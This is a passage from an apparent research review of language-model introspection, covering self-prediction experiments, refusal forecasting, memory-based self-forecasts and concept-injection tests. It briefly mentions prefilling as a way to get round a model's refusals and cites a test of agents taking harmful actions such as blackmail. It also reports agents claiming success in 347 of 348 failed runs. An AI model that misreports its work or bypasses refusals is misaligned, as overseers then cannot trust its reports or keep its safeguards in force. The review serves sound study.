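A sceptic can explain most of these results without assuming that the model has any self-knowledge. On this account, finetuning teaches the model to ignore the words "if you were asked". The model then treats "What would the third letter of your answer be?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?", which is an ordinary two-step problem, like naming the capital of the country where Mount Fuji stands.

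This reading fits the data well. A model that answers the shorter question will use its own choice of animal, so its answer will match its own behaviour better than another model's. If further training changes the choice, the letter changes with it. A network that carries forward several weighted candidate animals would also produce the calibrated spread of letters. The poor scores before training fit too, if untrained models process the hypothetical in a more complicated way and make errors.

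Binder and colleagues accept much of this, since they also propose that the model reasons in two steps inside the network. They point out that the model still can't answer by repeating itself. If its next country is "Togo", the correct second letter is "o", which is a different output. Their main reply is that the first step requires information that the training data doesn't provide. In most two-step problems, any capable model could work out the answer from facts in that data, but those facts don't determine which country Llama will name after Laos, Peru and Fiji. GPT-4o could not learn Llama's choices well even from thousands of examples.

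The disagreement is then largely about what counts as introspection. Skipping the "if" is close to the transparency method that Evans described for beliefs. How much it reveals depends on the prompt. The third letter of the answer to "What is the capital of France?" reveals almost nothing about the model. But whether a company should charge for software updates has no agreed answer, so a correct "I would choose the wealth-seeking option" reveals a preference however the model parsed the question. One could test the deflationary reading by giving the trained model the property question with every "you" removed. If accuracy stayed the same, the reference to itself would not be contributing to it.

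In the published version, Binder and colleagues add the caveat that an outsider's failure to predict a fact is informative but doesn't prove that the fact was impossible to derive from the data.

### Predicting oneself and predicting a near-twin

A model may also predict itself best because no other model resembles it as closely. Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, which could explain part of Llama's 17-point lead over GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior. A better test would compare Llama with an almost identical model. If that model predicts Llama as well as Llama does, then Llama isn't using anything unique to itself.

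Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, built this comparison into their test. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights. None received training in self-prediction. The subject was English grammar, plus a second experiment on word prediction. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$ that differ in one grammatical feature, a model's direct preference is the difference in the log probabilities it assigns to them:

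$$\Delta\text{Direct}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

They then asked the same model which sentence was better English, in eight different wordings, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. This gives a second quantity, $\Delta\text{Meta}$. For every pair of models $A$ and $B$, including each model paired with itself, they correlated $A$'s stated preferences with $B$'s direct ones. In simplified form, their analysis fits

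$$r(\Delta\text{Meta}_A,\Delta\text{Direct}_B)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{Sim}(A,B)+\beta_2\,[A=B]+\varepsilon,$$

where $\text{Sim}$ is the similarity of the two models, $[A=B]$ is 1 when they are the same model and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. A positive $\beta_1$ means only that similar models predict each other well. Introspection would show up as a positive $\beta_2$, an extra advantage for the model itself.

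Song, Mahowald and Hu found the similarity effect but no extra advantage for a model paired with itself. When they sorted pairs by relationship, self-pairs differed significantly from pairs of unrelated models, but not from pairs in the same family or pairs that differed only in their random start. The models scored above chance on grammar by both methods, so they had not misunderstood the task. But a model's two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

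Song, Mahowald and Hu's result contradicts Binder and colleagues less directly than it first appears to, because Song, Mahowald and Hu trained nothing, and Binder and colleagues' untrained models also did poorly. In addition, "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, so a model with excellent access to its own probabilities might reasonably answer from what it has read about grammar. The objection about similarity still holds, though, for any experiment that compares a model only with very different models. Lindsey, weighing both studies, still concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions.

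### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict on untrained models. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- *K-th word*: the model predicts a given word of its next reply.
- *Ethical dilemmas*: without reasoning, the model predicts the probabilities it would give two options after reasoning at length.
- *Prompt reconstruction*: the model sees a reply it wrote and picks which of several paraphrased questions produced it.
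- *Heads-Up*: the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Only the first two tasks test prediction. In the others, the model infers an input from an output. These other tasks also differ in how well they distinguish between models. Every model scored above 90% on Heads-Up, while most scored between 36% and 47% on prompt reconstruction. How far the prompt reconstruction scores exceed chance depends on the number of options. The task description implies five, which puts chance at 20%, but the printed prompt lists three, which puts it at 33%.

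Naphade and colleagues had the models predict one another's answers as well as their own. Models predicted their own answers better than other models did (p = 0.021). The researchers sensibly chose tasks on which models reply differently, since a self-advantage can't appear where every model gives the same answer. A further analysis subtracts each predictor's general skill and each target's general difficulty. None of this adjusts for similarity between models, so Song, Mahowald and Hu would expect this result even without introspection. The main table of scores also contains a row labelled "Self Introspection" whose average, 64.19%, is lower than that of five of the ten named models. The paper does not explain this row, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

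The most striking result comes from the dilemmas. Call the model's probabilities after reasoning $p$, its immediate answer $p^*$, and its prediction of its later answer $p'$. Naphade and colleagues measure how far each quick answer is from the reasoned one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is 0 when $q$ matches $p$ and grows as they separate. For GPT-5.2, $p'$ was much closer to $p$ than $p^*$ was. They take this as definitive evidence that the model has latent access to the conclusion it would reach by reasoning.

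The prompt could produce the same gain without any such access. The request for an immediate answer asks only for two probabilities. The request for a prediction describes a detailed step-by-step process and tells the model to focus on its "specific biases and tendencies as an AI model". This wording may well make an answer more cautious, and cautious answers can score much better on the divergence. If the model gives option A 95% immediately but 60% after reasoning, the divergence is about 0.56. If the longer prompt makes it reply 50% instead, the divergence falls to 0.02, although the model has predicted nothing about itself. Separating the two explanations would require control prompts of similar length and tone that ask, for instance, what a careful person would conclude. Naphade and colleagues report no such control. One printed version of their direct prompt does tell the model to think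 carefully, but it lacks the description of a future reasoning process and the remark about biases.

Naphade and colleagues' analysis of attention, the part of the network that determines how much each position in the text draws on the others, doesn't settle whether the model was predicting itself. They used Qwen3-32B, a different model from the one with the striking result, and measured its leaning towards A or B at successive layers. The leanings under the two prompts diverged at layer 60, where attention spread more widely over the text with the prediction prompt. Copying this attention pattern into the run with the direct prompt reproduced 23.9% of the shift in the answer, so the wider attention does have some causal effect. But a longer prompt also has more words to spread attention over, and Naphade and colleagues suggest that the effect is a broader consideration of the dilemma. A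 prompt that encourages more careful thought would have that effect whether or not the model was predicting itself.

In another experiment, Naphade and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary labels, then asked it what its first or second word would be. It got better at these predictions without having been trained on such questions. The researchers conclude that the model had learned to answer introspective questions about a prompt with its answer to the prompt itself, which is close to the deflationary reading the sceptic proposed.

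### Replications in 2026

Newer models can still learn the task. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training on four models with 30,000 examples and tested the models on behaviour categories left out of the training.

| Model | Most common answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2% | 45.8% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42.6% | 34.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7% | 52.9% | 64.7% |
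| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 62.2% | 71.4% |

Gemma and DeepSeek comfortably beat the baseline before any training. The 2024 models mostly could not, though they were tested on different items. Blandfort and Pawar did not train a second model on the same facts, so their experiment replicates the finding that models can learn to predict their own answers but doesn't test whether they do so better than another model could. The models' predictions of how often they would behave a certain way across many situations hardly changed after training.

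Results are mixed in studies that did include an outside model for comparison. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to train small open models to answer nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as how likely an edit to the prompt is to change their answer. Unlike the 2024 training, this improved performance on some question types the models had not practised. But Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, and an advantage in predicting one's own behaviour appeared only in some pairings, such as Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, also trained models to predict the effects of prompt edits, using behaviours found in real user conversations. Neither Qwen3-8B nor Llama-3.1-8B predicted its own behaviour better than a cross-trained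 model did.

Two other studies from 2026, which used explanations instead of bare forecasts, found that models have an advantage in explaining their own behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a third model predicted a model's behaviour better from that model's explanation of its own answer than from explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Hidden reasoning that only the model itself had seen could account for some of this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which produce no such reasoning, also had it. The other explainers all came from different model families, so the study does not settle the objection about similarity. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) is closer to Binder and colleagues' behaviour-change test. Training a model to explain an earlier version of itself changed its behaviour, and its explanations then matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour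 that had supplied the training labels. An external explainer scored 78.5% on the changed model, which was lower than the changed model's score on itself.

After training, small open models sometimes predict their own answers better than outsiders do, but often they don't, and the result seems to depend a lot on which models are paired and on the type of question. This advantage is weaker and less consistent than the one Binder and colleagues found for their more capable models.

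More capable models still make simple mistakes in predicting their own answers when they have not been trained to do so. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school arithmetic problem whose answer was 623, then inserted a short misleading statement. The answer changed to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. When shown both versions of the prompt and asked whether the insertion would change their answer, both models answered no. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions at 92%, reasoning that `max()` was the usual choice, but its code did so in only one of five samples. Opus had mentioned the alternative it preferred in practice, but treated it as rare. It seems to have based its forecast on what programmers normally do instead of simulating its own behavior.

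### Predicting refusals

Predicting refusals is one of the few kinds of self-prediction with an obvious use, since a system could send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, asked four models to predict whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, with two paraphrases of each, and then made the same request in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%.

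Llama's low score has an interesting cause. Gondil separates the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from a general lean towards one answer, using signal detection theory. If $H$ is the share of actual refusals that the model predicted, $F$ the share of answered requests that it wrongly expected to refuse, and $z$ the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)].$$

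A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a bias towards predicting refusal. Llama's $d'$ was 3.29, about the same as Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, but its $c$ was −0.86. Llama could distinguish well between requests it would refuse and requests it would answer, but it predicted refusal too often. A constant bias like this would be fairly easy to correct.

The high accuracies are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Gondil's requests came in five levels of harm, and two-thirds belonged to the lowest three. Models refused only 0.3% of requests at the third level, which was nominally borderline, and 57% of those at the fourth. If models always answer the two safest levels and always refuse the most harmful one, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels and an answer for the rest is right about 93% of the time. This matches Sonnet 4's accuracy without using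 information about any particular model. The study also can't show privileged access, because it didn't test whether other models could predict the same refusals.

Models predicted their own behaviour less accurately on requests where that behaviour varied. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 78% on requests a model usually answered, and to between 67% and 79% on those it usually refused. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since no yes-or-no forecast can always be right about a reply that varies. Confidence ratings could compensate for this, but they helped only some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top rating for 85% of requests and was right on 98.3% of them. Llama was right 76.3% of the time at its top rating, which was below its overall accuracy.

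Recognising a request one would refuse is also easier than writing such a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) needed questions that Claude Opus 5 would refuse. Asking Opus 5 to write them produced far fewer usable questions than generating candidates from a few examples and screening them by the same rule.

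## Using memory to work out what one would do

The models that Binder and colleagues tested had to predict their own behavior from the question alone. An agent with a log of its past conversations can also check how often it backed down when challenged. Developers usually add such memories so that agents can reuse what worked before. Researchers have studied how these memories affect agents' behavior much more than how well agents can use them to predict it.

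### Three stores

A behavioural record is a log of what the agent did in particular situations. Engineers call this episodic memory, a term from psychology. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as a store of specific past events indexed by context and time. For the pushback question, a useful entry would hold the exam question, the first answer, the user's exact words, the second answer, the model version, and a label for whether the agent gave way.

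A written self-description is a general statement such as "I keep a correct answer when a user objects without evidence". A developer may write it, or the agent may distil it from its own episodes, as *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes. It is quick to read, but it leaves out how many cases it is based on and what they had in common. An agent that repeats such a statement from its notes as if it had counted episodes overstates its evidence.

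General knowledge, or semantic memory, covers facts that don't depend on any one episode, such as what annoyed users tend to write. It doesn't have to include anything about the agent. When the agent has to imagine a situation, it uses this knowledge to fill in the details.

People may rely on records of their own behaviour more than they realise. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the late 1960s and early 1970s, people whose inner cues are weak infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. A woman asked whether she likes brown bread may reason that she must, since she is always eating it. Language models also benefit from such records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured rates of behaviour in related situations, the correlation between forecast and behaviour rose from 0.04 to 0.19, although an outside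 analyst with the same history predicted the behaviour better.

### From question to forecast

An agent could combine the three stores like this:

1. State the hypothetical in full, including who objects, in what words and after which answer.
2. Retrieve similar episodes from the record.
3. If enough of them match well, report how often the agent gave way.
4. Otherwise, construct the situation from general knowledge and pieces of remembered episodes, and run the ordinary decision process on it.
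5. Attach an uncertainty to the answer.
6. If the situation later arises, compare the act with the forecast and update the record.

For the second step, the software usually converts each situation into a list of numbers and compares the lists. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two lists $u$ and $v$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

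Most agents retrieve only a few episodes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital-records agent that retrieved four past cases per task and a driving agent that retrieved one. One good case may be enough to imitate, but it is useless for estimating a rate, because the frequency in a single episode is always 0 or 100%. Counting also requires the agent to find all the relevant episodes and reason across them. *REMem* (2026) argues that language agents could not yet do this effectively. Its memory system beat earlier ones by 13.4 percentage points on questions that required reasoning over events, and by 3.4 points on recollection.

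In the fourth step, the agent simulates itself in a situation assembled from memory. People seem to imagine the future in a similar way. Daniel Schacter and other psychologists have argued that people build imagined events from pieces of remembered ones, and some patients with amnesia have trouble imagining new scenes as well as recalling old ones.

In the last step, the agent should add only real acts to the record. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*, built an agent that imagines the results of several actions before choosing one, but updates its memory only after real interaction. Their agent predicts how its environment will respond, not what it will choose, but the same rule makes sense for self-prediction because an agent that recorded its own guesses would later count them as evidence. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026)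 proposes a more ambitious update, in which the agent asks after each act whether it followed its usual tendency and then edits the numbers that represent this tendency. The paper identifies turning a verbal reflection into a numerical edit as its main technical risk.

### Six times out of eight

Suppose the agent finds eight episodes that closely match the new one, and it gave way in six. The raw frequency is 75%, but eight cases are few. One standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of giving way as equally likely before the agent looks at the record. After $k$ cases of giving way in $n$ episodes, the distribution for the rate $\theta$ and its mean are

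$$\theta\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\;n-k+1),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta]=\frac{k+1}{n+2}=\frac{7}{10}.$$

The agent should therefore forecast a 70% chance of giving way. It is very uncertain about the underlying rate, which has a 95% chance of being between 40% and 93%.

Suppose the developer has retrained the model since those conversations. The episodes are now less relevant, so the agent might count each as half an episode. It then has the equivalent of three cases of giving way out of four, so the estimate is $(3+1)/(4+2)=2/3$, and the 95% range widens to between 28% and 95%. The estimate falls only because the prior now carries more weight. If the developer retrained the model specifically to resist pushback, the agent has a reason to lower its estimate further, which halving the weights doesn't account for.

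More generally, let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent gave way in episode $i$ and 0 if it did not, and give the episode a weight $w_i$:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1+\sum_i w_i x_i}{2+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, give a formula for such weights, which they use to choose how an agent should draw on its memory for a new task. For a new situation $s$ and an episode $s_i$ recorded at time $t_i$, it is

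$$w_i=\max(\mathrm{sim}(s_i,s),0)\cdot\gamma^{\,t_{\max}-t_i},$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the time of the latest retrieved episode and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how fast old episodes lose weight.

If a user actually objects, the episode counts in full because it comes from the current, retrained version of the agent. The estimate rises from 2/3 to 5/7 (about 71%) if the agent gives way and drops to 4/7 (about 57%) if it keeps its answer. A single outcome can't show whether 2/3 was a good forecast, so the agent needs to collect many forecasts near 2/3 and check whether it gave way in about two-thirds of those cases.

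### Supposing instead of looking up

To answer "Do I believe that *p*?", an agent can search its notes for *p*, or use the transparency method and consider whether *p* is true. "Would I believe *p* if I learned *e*?" is harder, because an agent that has never learned *e* has no note to look up. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a method in a 1929 footnote. He wrote that two people arguing about a conditional add its first half hypothetically to their stock of knowledge and argue on that basis about the second half.

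Later philosophers turned this into the Ramsey test. Let $K$ be everything the agent believes, and $K*e$ what it would believe after the smallest reasonable revision that makes room for $e$. Looking up a belief means checking whether $p\in K$. The Ramsey test accepts "if *e*, then *p*" exactly when $p\in K*e$. In the version for degrees of belief, the agent considers the conditional probability $P(p\mid e)$. (David Lewis proved in 1976 that the probability of the sentence "if *e*, then *p*" can't in general equal $P(p\mid e)$, but a forecaster needs only the conditional probability.)

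Suppose an assistant gives answer B an 80% chance of being right and answer C 20%, so that it doesn't currently believe C. It then supposes that the user quotes a reference book in favour of C. If it thinks such a quotation has a 90% chance of appearing when C is right and a 10% chance when B is right, then

$$P(C\mid e)=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx0.69.$$

The assistant can answer that it would probably come to believe C, although nothing in its memory records that belief.

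The test needs two changes before an agent can use it to predict its own behavior. First, the agent must suppose that it has *learned* *e*, not just that *e* is true. Let *e* be "this user is testing me and I have no way of noticing". An agent that supposes *e* accepts, within the supposition, that it is being tested, but in the real situation it would not believe this. Second, the test covers how the agent could reasonably revise its beliefs, while a prediction must also account for the agent's faults. For example, an assistant may correctly reason that "Are you sure?" alone contains no evidence and should not change its belief, but still back down when a user actually asks.

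A supposition may also require the agent to set aside something it knows. Christian and Mazor tested this with their yes-or-no decisions about people. They showed the model the full case, then a version without race and gender, and told it to answer as if it had seen only the edited version. GPT-4.1's answers still differed by 7.25 on the log-odds scale from those it gave when it hadn't seen race and gender, and Qwen2.5-7B's by 3.81. These differences were roughly two and three times as large, respectively, as without the instruction. Their experiment removes a fact instead of adding one, so it is limited evidence of how well models suppose new facts. But the pushback question can also require the assistant to set knowledge aside. An assistant asked "Would you abandon a correct answer?" learns from the question that its answer is correct, which it would not know for certain in a real exchange.

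### Eighty-three forecasts and the acts that followed

Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, compared what an agent predicted it would do with what it later did. The agent combined a language model with a separate module that tracks personality, mood and past experience. Lan gave it four personality profiles and nine social situations, such as an unexpected dinner invitation. The agent first read the opening description and predicted its action. It then received more information in stages and acted. Finally, it saw the record of its prediction and action, and assessed and explained any change. Of 108 planned sequences, 83 were complete.

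The agent kept its predicted choice in 30 of the 83 cases, kept the choice but carried it out differently in 40, and chose something else in 13, all of which came from two situations. It stuck to its basic choice 84% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because many social situations have one obviously decent response that anyone could predict.

In the dinner invitation scenario, the agent expected to decline in eight of the ten complete sequences, but it went in seven of those eight. In one, it planned to stay at home, then learned that a possible professional contact would be there and decided to go briefly. The agent made its forecasts before it had the new information, so the misses don't show that it was wrong about its own dispositions. A fairer test would ask in advance, "If a useful contact were going, would you go?" Lan did compare the forecasts with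 the agent's first-stage responses, but only by similarity of wording, which doesn't establish whether the choice was the same.

The study also reports an average "prediction alignment" of 1.988 out of 2. This score cannot be a hit rate, because all 13 sequences in which the agent changed its choice received the full 2.

The agent did better at the last step of the procedure, comparing a forecast with an act. A manual check of the ten dinner sequences showed that it recognised all seven reversals. In two other sequences it got details of the record wrong, once confusing a private message with a public reply. Its overall labels were also loose. It labelled only two of the 13 changed choices as changed, eight as partially consistent and three as consistent. Lan explains that these labels refer to the agent's guiding principles, not to its acts. To count its past choices, an agent should therefore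 log its acts, not its own verdicts on consistency.

### Old episodes and changed tools

In a separate simulation, Lan put agents through twelve social events and let their personality settings change with experience. After repeated betrayals, one agent switched at the fifth event from accommodating others to detaching itself. After eight events, its record contained four responses of each kind. Counting them equally gives a 50% chance of detachment at the next event, but the agent detached itself at all four remaining events.

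Faster forgetting would have helped here. With Wang and colleagues' weights, equal similarity and $\gamma=1/2$, the estimate is 72%. But at that setting all the remembered episodes together count as no more than two, so an agent with stable behaviour would discard most of its evidence. The right $\gamma$ depends on how fast the agent is changing, which the agent may not know.

An agent's memories can become out of date because its environment has changed, even if the agent has not. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six models calendar, task-list and mail tools and changed one detail between an earlier task and a final one without telling them, for example by reversing which end of a priority scale was highest. The documentation gave the permitted numbers but not their meaning. Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of final tasks, agents with valid experience in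 100%, and agents with out-of-date experience in 23%. In every run with out-of-date experience, the agent's first attempt used the old meaning.

A behavioural record would have predicted these acts perfectly, because the agents kept doing what they had done before, but it would have been badly wrong about whether the acts succeeded. With complete documentation, the agents themselves reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. If the software stores such a report as the outcome, the record will contain a false success. It worked to check the stored result after each attempt, but this took more than twice as many model calls.

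### The wrong sort of similar

A current and accurate record still misleads an agent that retrieves the wrong episodes. Lu and colleagues score the similarity of two texts by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in either. By this measure, "I checked the book and it is B" scores 7/11 against "I have not checked the book but it is B", and only 1/11 against "Page 40 gives B". To predict whether an assistant will give way, the agent needs episodes that match on whether the user offers evidence, but here word overlap favors the message without evidence. Embeddings trained to capture meaning should do better, though they may still match episodes by the topic of the exam question instead of the kind of pressure.

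Similar cases mislead more often in some tasks than in others. *Self-Evolving Time-Series Forecasting Agents with Episodic Memory and Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes an agent that chooses a forecasting tool after seeing how each tool performed in similar past cases. This memory improved its forecasts in 61.4% of cases and worsened them in 20.0%.

An agent that constructs the situation doesn't have to search memory for a match, but the constructed version may lack whatever drives the behaviour in reality. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by generating stand-in scenarios, running each model on them and using its measured behaviour as the forecast. This is better than imagination in one respect, because the real decision process makes every choice. The forecasts still had a correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour on the original tests. Showing the original test questions to the scenario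 generator did not help (0.11). The method did much better on one test, of whether agents take harmful actions such as blackmail, where the correlation was 0.56. Running the same scenario many times would reduce random error, but it can't correct a scenario that leaves out what drives the behaviour.

An agent that imagines the consequences of its actions can imagine the outcome it wants instead of the one it would get. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent looking for a CD in a simulated house. The agent considered walking to a garbage can where it was already standing, and imagined arriving and finding the CD. This raised the score of a useless move from 6.82 to 7.47, above the best available action. With the environment's true response, "Nothing happens", the score fell to 5.04. An assistant imagining pushback from a user could make a similar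 mistake by imagining that the user accepts its first explanation.

### Records that change the agent

In most agents with memory, the record also shapes behaviour, because the agent reads past episodes before it acts. Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output followed the old output, including any mistakes in it. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, but Xu and colleagues saw much the same copying in newer ones. The hospital-records agent's accuracy was 16.9% with a fixed memory, 13.0% when it stored everything it did, and 38.9% when it stored only correct answers.

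This makes the forecast of 70% unstable. An agent that reads "I gave way in six of eight similar cases" just before a user objects might treat those cases as a precedent and give way more often, or as a warning and give way less. If $h(x)$ is the rate at which the agent gives way after reading a record that shows a rate of $x$, the record predicts its behaviour correctly only when $h(x)=x$. If the agent copies its past behaviour, a bad forecast can also look good, because reading that it gives way causes the agent to do so.

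Written self-descriptions can also perpetuate their own mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe a loop in which a mistaken rule influences what an agent does, the agent's acts enter the record, and the agent then infers the same rule from them. Deleting the rule doesn't remove the episodes it produced. In their experiments, agents that retrieved raw episodes outperformed agents that retrieved stored rules in seven of nine combinations of model and task. The method with the highest success rate in seven of the nine was to keep the episodes, write temporary guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and then discard that guidance. The experiments measured success on household, shopping and science tasks rather than accuracy of self-prediction, but the results favour counting episodes afresh over trusting an old summary.

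Developers can prevent the most direct form of this feedback by keeping the forecasting log out of the text the agent reads when it acts. But training a model on its record lets the record affect its behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on the models' own measured behaviour, that behaviour changed, and the models' new self-descriptions partly fitted the models as they were before finetuning.

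## Detecting and reporting internal states

An agent that searches its own log uses evidence that anyone with the log could use. Reading its current internal state might give it information nobody else has, but this is hard to test because researchers rarely know what state a model is in, so they can't tell an accurate report from one that is only plausible. In concept injection, researchers get around this problem by putting a known pattern into the network and then asking the model about it. Lindsey introduced the test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using Claude models up to Opus 4.1. Most later work repeats the test, varies it or disputes what it measures.

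### How concept injection works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded this list at one layer just before the reply began, and subtracted the average list for the same request about other words. For a concept $c$, the pattern is

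$$v_c=a_c-\bar a.$$

He then added the pattern to the same layer while the model was reading something unrelated, which changes the residual stream $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha v_c,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. Researchers also call this steering, because a strong enough injection makes the model talk about bread.

The unrelated text is a short conversation about the experiment. The user explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on half of the trials. After the model replies "Ok", the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model answers.

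Another model grades the replies. A reply succeeds if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought, names the right concept, and makes the claim before it mentions the concept. The order matters because a steered model tends to bring up the concept anyway, and it could then infer the thought from its own text.

The researcher counts false alarms by asking the same question without injecting anything and recording how often the model still says yes. A high hit rate is evidence of detection only if it exceeds this false-alarm rate, because a model that always says yes would have a high hit rate without detecting anything.

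### Claude's results

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and neither gave a false alarm in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The 20% is a best case, because Lindsey tried many layers and strengths and reports the best combination. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

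The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually did not detect it. When it was strong, the concept dominated the reply. Injecting "vegetables", for example, produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the model reported no injected thought even though the injection was visibly affecting its reply, as when it added that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful replies contained details that nobody could check, such as a claim that the thought felt like a light coming on in a dark room.

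The injection may make the model inclined to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought may be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a version that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, but it had to be told about the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, and only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

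### Words placed in the model's mouth

In another test, Lindsey examines a more natural use of internal states, telling one's own output from someone else's. In prefilling, software writes the beginning of a chat assistant's reply, or all of it, and the model then continues as if it had written those words. People use prefilling to get around a model's refusals.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually apologised and called it an accident. In other trials, he also injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. Opus 4.1 then called the word an accident significantly less often, and it sometimes made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different word's pattern, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled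 answer, did not have this effect.

This is good evidence that the model compares the word with activations from before the answer. Lindsey interprets those activations as an intention to say a particular word. A less generous interpretation is that the injection made the sentence seem to be about bread, so "bread" looked like a reasonable reply. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection hadn't overwritten the text, but it may have changed what the model associated with it. The effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests the two abilities use different mechanisms.

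### Detection that does not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then switched the injection off and asked the model whether it detected a thought. Since the injection was over and had not affected the visible text, the model could answer only from stored results of its earlier processing.

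They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, which is much cheaper than collecting thousands of answers. With a plain description of the experiment, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document that explained how a transformer (the type of network that language models use) could access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. Averaging the hit rate and the rate of correct denials gives an accuracy of

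$$\frac{0.399+0.992}{2}\approx70\%,$$

where guessing would give 50%.

The explanation in the document can't be the whole reason for the improvement. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told the model that they had finetuned its weights, the same document brought accuracy to 84%, higher than with the true description. Accuracy also reached 84% when they replaced the document with meaningless filler text and asked a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". In Llama-3.3-70B, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. These differences suggest that the prompt affects how readily the model answers yes at least as much as it informs the model about its own workings.

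The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens to see what the network would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64 and then fell sharply in the last few layers. A test of only the final answers can therefore miss a signal inside the network. The researchers suggest that training may have taught the model to deny having unusual abilities, but they did not test this.

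### Noticing something without knowing what

A model may detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting a thought in 3.6 to 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama in 4.3 to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%. The comparable figure for Claude is 20%.

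"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Both models tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, an injection of "trumpets" should at least have produced guesses about music.

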